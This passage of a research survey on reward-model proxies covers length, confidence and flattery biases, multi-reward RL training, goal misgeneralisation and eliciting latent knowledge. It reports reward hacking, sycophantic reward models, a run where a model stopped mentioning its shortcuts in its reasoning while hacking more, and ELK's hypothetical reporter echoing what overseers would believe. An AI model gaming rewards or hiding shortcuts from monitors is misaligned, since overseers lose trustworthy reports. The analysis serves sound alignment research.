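| No reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Wrong question and solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

With the strong solver, the reward model added just 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by only 0.4 points. The weak solver's results are more informative because the reward model helped more. It added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so removing the question eliminated almost a third of the gain.

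Xu and colleagues found that the reward models they tested could often choose a good solution without seeing the question. They conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent and don't understand the problem, which is a broader claim than the results support. A solution usually repeats the relevant numbers and shows the working, so a competent person could also find many arithmetic errors without the question. Doing well without the question therefore doesn't establish that a model relies on a proxy such as tidy presentation.

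Giving the models the wrong question did much more harm than giving them no question, so they do use the question when they have it. Changing the numbers in a question also changed their scores a lot, as it should, because a correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one. A better test for a proxy would compare a correct solution with an equally well-argued solution to a slightly different problem, so that identifying the correct one would require the question.

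In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make reward models depend more on the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer alone, then use the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's training. In effect, an answer gets a lower reward if it reveals little about what the user asked. This raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, a standard test set, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder did not distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, so it measures relevance rather than quality. It also treats a refusal to answer a harmful request as off-topic, so the researchers switch the adjustment off when it conflicts too strongly with the label.

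### Learned rewards for simulated robots

The reward models discussed so far scored answers that other models had already written. Reinforcement learning tests a reward more severely, because it trains a policy, the network that chooses actions, to earn as much reward as it can. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a policy optimises a reward learned from preferences.

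The experiments used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to decide which of two recorded attempts was better. They then trained a reward model on 52,326 such comparisons. The labels contained no human errors, and the inputs contained everything needed to compute the true reward.

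| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards caused the failure, since reinforcement learning did find behaviour that they scored highly. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy that reached the target. The high-scoring policy folded the arm and spun it very fast.

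In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its accuracy because speeds didn't vary much. Suppose a learned reward subtracts the distance to the target, which is between 0 and 1, and adds 0.02 per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5, speed never adds more than 0.1. But a policy that reaches a speed of 100 gets 2 points for it, while approaching the target can add at most 1. A feature can therefore have little effect on the reward model's predictions on test data and still control the policy's behaviour.

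Speed is a nuisance feature, a feature that doesn't affect the true reward. Removing nuisance features from the reaching task greatly improved the policy, and performance got worse almost in proportion to how many remained. Removing them from the feeding task didn't help, because the model had misused a relevant feature. Most recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance. The reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

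The scratching task gives the clearest evidence that a feature's difficulty matters. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, enough movement since the last contact and not too much force. The reward model received all the measurements needed to detect this, but it failed to learn how to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no nuisance features. When Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred, the policy's performance improved greatly. This input contained no new information, but it made the intended signal easy to extract.

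In other experiments, the reward model lacked necessary information. In one version of the feeding task, its input didn't include the food, so it learned to reward bringing the spoon near the mouth. The policy spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it. Random noise in the preferences also made the policies much worse, even when the reward model's test accuracy didn't fall.

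One possible remedy is to choose comparisons that separate the proxy from the true goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this in small grid worlds. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, still water predicts success, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere.

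The method picks the recorded attempts that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then places each in a single ranking of all attempts chosen so far. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of comparisons. The ordinary method failed in some runs and succeeded in others, depending on the random seed, as we would expect if the data don't determine which feature to learn. With only five runs per method, the evidence for an improvement is modest. The ranking method can't help if every recorded attempt has the same flaw.

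### Length, confidence and style in current reward models

Reward models for text still have biases that researchers have known about for years, but some of these biases now run in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader of a current benchmark. To measure length bias, they collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. An unbiased model should rank the padded answer above the incorrect one as often as it ranks the short correct answer above it.

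The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually preferred a correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

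The other biases were more uniform across models. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also favoured answers that agreed with the user, endorsing a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise get right.

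To study style, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of several others. For each of the five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between this measure and the reward was about 0.1, though some individual correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. They didn't hold the answers' quality constant. If one language model tends to write better answers, text that resembles its writing may deserve a higher reward, so these correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the results on length and hedging.

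Some of the biases were easy to separate from the rest of the reward. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's last layer. This reduced length bias with little loss of overall accuracy, and similar corrections worked for hedging. Agreement with the user was harder to remove because it shared a direction with useful information. Removing that direction also made the models less willing to accept a user's correct suggestion.

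### Whether the labels or the network caused the bias

A reward model may give higher scores to long answers because its labellers preferred them, or because length is so easy to detect that the network gives it more weight than the labels justify.

The labels set a benchmark for how much weight length deserves. In RLHF-V, the longer answer was chosen 67.8% of the time. If a model knew nothing else about two answers, the score gap that best fits the labels would be

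$$\ln\frac{0.678}{0.322} \approx 0.74$$

If lengthening an answer without otherwise changing it raises its score by much more than this, the network relies on length more than the labels alone can explain. A smaller effect could still be undesirable, because people who correct an answer may lengthen it by adding missing facts, and the network should then reward the facts, not the extra words.

Length is just as easy to detect whether a model rewards or penalises it, so ease alone can't explain the direction of a bias. The reversal in newer models suggests that the training data determine the direction. But the strength of a bias depends on more than the data. Fein and colleagues tested two models from the same training pipeline and language model family, one with 0.6 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. The smaller model accepted wrong suggestions 43% of the time and the larger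 one 24%, although each was tested only on questions it could answer. If the labels were the only cause, we would expect these figures to be closer.

On RewardBench 2, a broad set of prompts, the rewards from one of the newer models had a correlation of 0.27 with answer length, even though the model belongs to a family trained to avoid length bias. The model may still favor length, or longer answers may have been better on those prompts. Only a test that changes the length while keeping the content fixed can distinguish these possibilities.

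### Penalising known shortcuts

If designers know which features they don't want the model to use, they can penalise them directly. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM. It measures features such as length, vocabulary and flattery in each answer, using simple rules for some and GPT-4o's ratings for others. The training loss for a pair is then

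$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

Here Δ is the usual score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and ρ_j is the correlation between the reward and feature j over a batch. K measures how similar the two answers are on the listed features, from near 0 for very different answers to 1 for matching ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

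The second term penalizes correlation between the reward and the listed features. If the reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.2 with flattery, the squared correlations sum to 0.25 + 0.04, or 0.29. With λ₂ = 0.1, this adds 0.029 to the loss, which gradient descent can reduce by weakening the correlations.

The first term makes the model learn more from pairs that the listed features can't separate. If the score gap is 1 and λ₁ is 0.1, two answers that match on every listed feature have a pull of 0.289 instead of 0.269. This 7% increase is much smaller than the sixfold difference in the earlier reweighting example.

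PRISM reduced the reward's correlations with length, tone and flattery to nearly zero. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same collection of datasets. But it scored only 46.9% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, so style could still mislead it despite the near-zero correlations.

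A correlation of zero may also be the wrong target. If better answers tend to be longer, an accurate reward should correlate somewhat with length. The features Ye and colleagues measure include helpfulness and creativity, and pushing the reward's correlation with helpfulness towards zero would remove part of the intended signal.

### Finding sensitive examples during training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for training pairs in which the current model's preference depends on presentation. Before training, they use fixed rules to make versions of each chosen answer with different formatting, wording or tone but nearly the same content. During training, they check how the reward model scores these versions against the rejected answer. A pair's sensitivity s is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for each version that reverses the preference. The pair's weight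 in the loss is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Suppose the original score gap is 0.6, and two altered versions give gaps of 0.5 and 0.2. The changes are 0.1 and 0.4, so s is 0.25 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.75. If removing the formatting from another pair moves its gap from 0.8 to −0.2, that change alone is 1, so the pair's weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

This raised accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. But when Liu and colleagues calculated the weights for the smaller model only once, before training, its accuracy on the hard examples fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Updating the weights more often steadily improved the results. A pair's sensitivity thus depends on what the network has learned so far and can't be calculated from the dataset in advance.

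The method finds sensitive examples automatically, but it can't discover new kinds of proxy, because people choose the rules for altering the answers. If no rule removed subtle flattery, a pair whose winning answer relied on it would keep its full weight. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a model's score gaps leaves its rankings the same, but it also doubles how much each gap changes when the answers are altered, so the method reduces the weights of more pairs.

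### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A correction can make a policy worse even when it removes the bias it targets. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a current reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, the unit of text a language model processes. It compared two penalty strengths with no penalty, using four training runs for each of the three settings.

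At its strongest setting, the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable predictor of whether its answers were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty hadn't changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

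The paper's explanation is that the policy could no longer earn reward through length, so it earned reward by sounding confident instead. Expressions of doubt add length, and reward models tend to give them lower scores, so a policy that drops them gains in both ways. This fits the rise in confidence, but the loss of accuracy may have another cause. A model under pressure to be brief might leave out reasoning it needs to reach the right answer. Training a model to write equally short answers without the reward model would help separate the two effects.

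A simple calculation shows how removing one bias can increase another feature without changing how much the reward favours it. Suppose length and confidence vary across a model's answers with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of −0.5, so that longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the features are normally distributed and this penalty has a strength of 1, the best policy shifts each feature by its own reward weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight:

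| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward favours both | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Length removed from the reward | 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

The reward for length holds confidence down because long answers are less confident, so confidence rises once the designers remove length from the reward. If the correlation between length and confidence had been +0.5, the same correction would have lowered the shift in confidence from 1 to 0.5. The effect of a correction therefore depends on the policy being trained as well as on the reward model.

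*Reward Bias Substitution* uses a similar model to prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes too much. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. The proof constructs four starting policies for which every such test gives the same results, although optimising the corrected reward leads to different outcomes. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers have to optimise policies against the reward before and after the correction and measure what changes.

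The paper also describes a correction that looks successful on the wrong measurement. An earlier method estimates the overall trend between length and reward and subtracts it. Across answers to many prompts, this cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the one they started with.

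Length and agreement with the user may be linked in a similar way. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave in to users in the reinforcement learning experiment.

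A paper that reviewed 30 earlier studies of bias correction found that 12 reported better policies without measuring whether other biases had grown, and that none had enough evidence to rule this out. It recommends optimising at least two different starting policies against a corrected reward, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with users as well as accuracy.

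## Reinforcement learning with an easy and a hard reward

A reward model has to learn from labels what its designers want. When a language model trains on maths problems, designers can instead have a program compare each final answer with the known solution. This reward measures the intended signal directly, but it is hard to earn. If the designers add a second reward that is easier to earn, such as one for short answers, the model may learn to earn that one and get worse at maths.

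### How answers compete within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model write several answers to each question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by adding up its rewards, subtracting the group's average total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

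Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, pointed out that this calculation can erase the difference between one reward and two. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. GDPO, the method they propose, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| First answer | Second answer | Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
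|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, long | wrong, short | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| wrong, long | correct, short | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| wrong, short | correct, short | 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| wrong, short | correct, long | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantages in the first three rows, even though the second answer scores higher on both rewards in one of them. GDPO gives that row different advantages from the other two. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

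The methods agree in the last row, where the two rewards conflict. If every answer's total reward is 1, each answer's advantage for length is exactly the negative of its advantage for correctness, so with equal weights they cancel in a group of any size. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that GDPO keeps a useful signal when three answers each earn one reward in different ways. GDPO gives a finer signal than GRPO, but it doesn't favour correctness over length.

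### Short answers first, correct answers later

Liu and colleagues used two methods, GRPO and GDPO, to train DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition maths problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, nearly all its answers met the length limit within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during that time. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

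On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the original model exceeded the length limit in 91.5% of its answers and was right 29.8% of the time. GDPO reduced the share of overlong answers to 6.5%, and accuracy barely changed, at 29.4%. GRPO reduced the share to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. Some of the long answers presumably contained reasoning that the model needed, so the two rewards would conflict to some extent under any training method.

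One possible remedy is to reduce the weight on the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25.

GRPO's arithmetic partly explains this. If two answers are both wrong and only one is short, their totals are 0 and w, where w is the length weight. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into −0.71 and 0.71 whatever w is. The weight therefore has no effect on any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so it doesn't have this problem, and its results shifted a little more.

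### Paying for length only when the answer is right

A conditioned reward gives points for the easy behaviour only if the model also achieves the hard one. Here, a short answer gets the length reward only if it is correct. In the last row of the table above, the short wrong answer would get 0 points and the long correct one would still get 1, so training would favour the correct answer.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | Overlong AIME answers |
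|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning also removed most of the early fall in correctness and made the effect of changing the length weight steady and predictable. The accuracy gain is less certain, because AIME has 30 problems a year and 4.6 points is therefore between one and two problems. On the four other maths benchmarks, the change under GDPO ranged from −0.4 to +1.9 points.

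Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of modest weight changes to the difference in difficulty between the rewards, but the size of the rewards may explain it just as well. With a length weight of w, the last two policies in the table would receive average rewards of 0.531 + 0.998w and 0.577 + 0.877w on AIME under the ordinary reward. The less accurate policy receives more whenever w is above 0.38. It would therefore still receive more at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, but not at 0.25, the weight at which the behaviour changed. Averaging over all five benchmarks puts the threshold at 0.31.

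This comparison is rough because the training problems differ from the benchmarks and GDPO doesn't maximise the plain sum of the rewards. Still, it suggests that a model can sacrifice correctness without any failure to learn, because its designers rewarded brevity too heavily.

### When one reward falls as the total rises

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They tried many established methods of combining the rewards. On some models, every method improved some objectives while others got worse or stalled. Another model improved on all three objectives with the same methods.

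They explain the problem with a covariance law. If a small training step of size η raises a combined score s, the average value of one reward r changes by approximately

$$\Delta r \approx \eta \times \text{mean over questions of } \mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

The covariance between r and the combined score s is taken over the answers the model currently gives to a question. It is positive if answers with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on r. If s is a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance is the same weighted sum of r's covariances with each reward, including r's covariance with itself, which is its variance. A large weight on an easy reward, such as one for short or clear answers, can therefore make the covariance negative for a harder reward that tends to be higher for longer or less clear answers.

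Suppose a model can give either a correct answer that is long and unclear, for a total reward of 1, or a wrong answer that is short and clear, for a total reward of 2. It initially gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The covariance between accuracy and total reward is then 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1), or −0.16, so accuracy should fall. In Lu and Jiang's model of training, each step adds η times the difference in reward to the log-odds of the wrong answer. With η = 0.5, ten steps raise the probability of the wrong answer from 20% to 97%, so accuracy falls from 80% to 3% while the average total reward rises from 1.2 to almost 2.

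Because the covariance depends on the model's current answers, its sign can change during training. Accuracy can improve and then decline, even if some policy would do well on every objective. Lu and Jiang's remedy is to monitor the covariances and adjust the weights to keep every covariance positive.

However, the law doesn't explain the early fall in correctness in Liu and colleagues' experiment. With two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight, a correct answer earns at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 1, so the covariance between correctness and the total reward can't be negative. The same is true if each reward is normalised separately. Under the law, the answers to each question change independently, but a real network uses the same weights for every question. The model could have learned to be brief on problems that need little reasoning, and then been too brief on the others.

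*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies similar mathematics, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, to traits that the reward doesn't measure. In its simulations, traits correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that no sampled answer had couldn't change at all. Likewise, if a model never solves a certain kind of problem, even a very large reward for solving it gives no signal.

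### How often a reward distinguishes between answers

A reward affects a GRPO or GDPO update only when some answers in a group earn more of it than others. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, call the fraction of groups where this happens the reward's active-group density. If each answer independently earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, the density for groups of G answers is

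$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Answers that earn the reward | Density, groups of 4 | Density, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 87.5% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 14.9% |

Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's signal by adding up its squared advantages over a batch. Under GDPO, every group in which the reward varies contributes the same amount, G − 1, so the total is proportional to density. A reward therefore produces little signal when the model almost never or almost always earns it.

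This helps to explain why correctness recovers. The features in gradient starvation share a single loss, but the two rewards here have separate signals, so when the model masters the length limit, only the length signal fades. In batches that Zheng and colleagues logged at step 40, GDPO's normalisation would have given length 31–46% as much signal as correctness, falling to less than 4% after about step 60.

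It doesn't explain why length improves first, since both rewards can vary in many groups at the start. One likely reason is that brevity is the same behaviour on every problem, so updates from different problems reinforce one another, whereas solving each problem may take different knowledge. Neither team tested this.

To check that density matters, Zheng and colleagues trained models to call software tools and varied the group size while keeping the total number of answers per step at 2,048. Larger groups made a reward for correct formatting denser, and the models learned the format sooner, as the formula predicts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives broader support with an equation in which a reward rises at a rate proportional to its standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79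 with the gains in 318 runs.

A reward's density can also show that it is hard to earn, even if it is simple to state. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially produced the required format only 4.7% of the time. When they trained it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it got better at choosing tools but never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness probably outweighed differences in format.

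Zheng and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to rewards that vary less often. If correctness varies in 80% of groups and length in 5%, it multiplies the length advantages by the square root of 80/5, which is 4. Giving a neglected reward more weight makes sense, but on maths problems the reward that varies less often soon becomes the easy one. After 50 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model, the symmetric version cut overlong answers from GDPO's 6.8% to 1.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%. The untrained model's accuracy was 64.7%. A second version, which amplifies only positive advantages, was better than GDPO on both measures, with 58.3% accuracy and 3.7% overlong answers.

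*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) takes the opposite approach and shifts weight away from rewards that are close to their maximum, so it would give less weight to a nearly perfect length reward. Which approach is better depends on whether the designers care more about the last few overlong answers or about the problems the model still gets wrong.

### Separate normalisation on other tasks

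Image generators can face a similar conflict between rewards. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained one, FLUX.1-dev, with a learned score for how much people would like a picture and a checklist of whether the picture matched its prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse; for example, a generator rewarded only for appeal followed its prompts less faithfully. This is a multimodal form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers want. Training on both rewards with GDPO improved both, and faithfulness rose more than when it was the only reward. The two rewards evidently didn't fundamentally conflict, but the result doesn't show which was easier to earn.

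*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports worse results. Four variants of GDPO failed to beat its existing method, which combines the rewards into one score. It argues that weighting every reward equally diluted the correctness signal, and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. Some of the failures had other causes, such as a crash and a lack of memory, so they are weak evidence against separate normalisation. But the recommendation agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they conditioned the length reward.

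### Agents that ran past the coin

In all these experiments, the model kept earning the reward it had learned to earn, but an agent can also learn to earn its reward in training and then pursue something else in a new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward.

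During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. Running right was a fully redundant proxy for seeking the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

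Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. This fits the compression argument that the number of exceptions matters more than their share of the data, since 2% of the levels an agent plays can be a large number. The exceptions must also clearly contradict the proxy. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner would have brought it close to the cheese anyway.

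The proxy can also be a step towards the reward. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of them. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agents came across them more often than they earned a reward.

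Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that learns to estimate future reward and guides the training of the actor, which chooses moves. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor had learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the reward, although they had trained together on the same one.

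Goal misgeneralisation differs from a badly chosen reward. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' model scored well on its rewards when it gave short wrong answers, because the designers rewarded brevity.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related case. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty on reward hacking affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking here means taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem it is meant to check.

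During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model wasn't taking fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

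In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased, which could have happened simply because shortcuts earned reward.

As with length and correctness, the model could improve its score in an easy way, by no longer mentioning shortcuts, or in a hard way, by giving them up and solving the problems properly. But Liu and colleagues wanted brevity, and their correctness reward kept checking the answers after the model had learned to be brief. Google's designers gained nothing from a model that kept quiet about its shortcuts, because a penalty that depends on the model mentioning a shortcut no longer discourages the shortcut once the model stops mentioning it.

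## When the overseer's labels cannot separate proxy from intent

A penalty on the shortcuts that a model mentions in its reasoning can't discourage the ones it leaves out. Designers might instead train a model to answer questions about what is really happening, but this takes labelled answers, and people can reliably label only the cases they understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that the model might learn to give the answer a person would reach instead of reporting what it has worked out itself, because both would fit the labels.

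### Two ways to answer the same question

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, even if the footage doesn't reveal it.

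The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator finds the activations that represent the diamond and puts their content into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the planned actions alone. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The intended signal is what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the proxy is what a person would believe.

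*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that the human simulator needn't be aiming to please its overseers, though people often assume it is. It could be trying to answer correctly and still fail, because it works out the answer for itself instead of looking it up in the predictor. Training on questions that people can answer doesn't give it the ability to answer harder ones. An honest motive therefore wouldn't be enough, and the designers need a reporter with the right structure.

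### When each reporter is simpler

The direct translator at first looks simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a way to draw conclusions from it, while the translator only has to specify how human concepts correspond to the predictor's activations. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that ordinary training would find the translator.

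They worry that the translator will get longer as predictors grow and use concepts further from human ones, while the length of the human simulator depends on the human's model, which stays the same. Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and explain these counts with a few kinds of moving or flickering objects. The human simulator has to store how the objects behave, and the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one.

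Suppose there are five kinds of object, each cell in a pattern takes one bit to store, and the human model takes 50,000 bits. If each pattern has 1,000 cells, the translator takes 5,000 bits and is much shorter than the human model. If each has 20,000 cells, the translator takes 100,000 bits and is longer. The human model might grow too, but Christiano and colleagues expect it to grow more slowly than the patterns. A predictor may also contain a good model of people, since it has to predict a world with people in it. A reporter that reused this model could simulate a human with few extra bits.

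Penalising the reporter for using a lot of computation might help, because the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But if human reasoning is quick to imitate, translating from a very large predictor could still take longer than imitating a human. Another idea is to penalise the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, such as the final footage. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen, so a reporter that uses the earliest results it can may base its answers on what people will believe.

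These arguments describe possible failures and don't estimate how likely they are. The researchers want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can construct a plausible counterexample. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* applies the same standard to 197 proposals from a public contest. Some proposals would reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's activations, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using the activations as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible.

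### Perfect labels and labels with mistakes

The argument has two versions, depending on whether people ever make labeling mistakes. If they label only what they are sure of and are always right, the proxy fits the labels as well as the intended signal does, and the outcome depends on which reporter gradient descent finds more easily.

If people make mistakes, the human simulator can reproduce those that follow from what they saw. The translator's true answers don't match those labels, so the simulator fits the data better. A learner with no preference for simple rules would choose the simulator. One that prefers simple rules could still choose the translator when there is little data. If the translator is 2,000 bits shorter and 1% of the labels contain predictable mistakes, the earlier formula gives a crossover at about 24,800 examples. Beyond that, more data of the same kind favours the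 simulator, just as more data favoured the watermark rule. Random slips don't have this effect, because the simulator can't predict them either.

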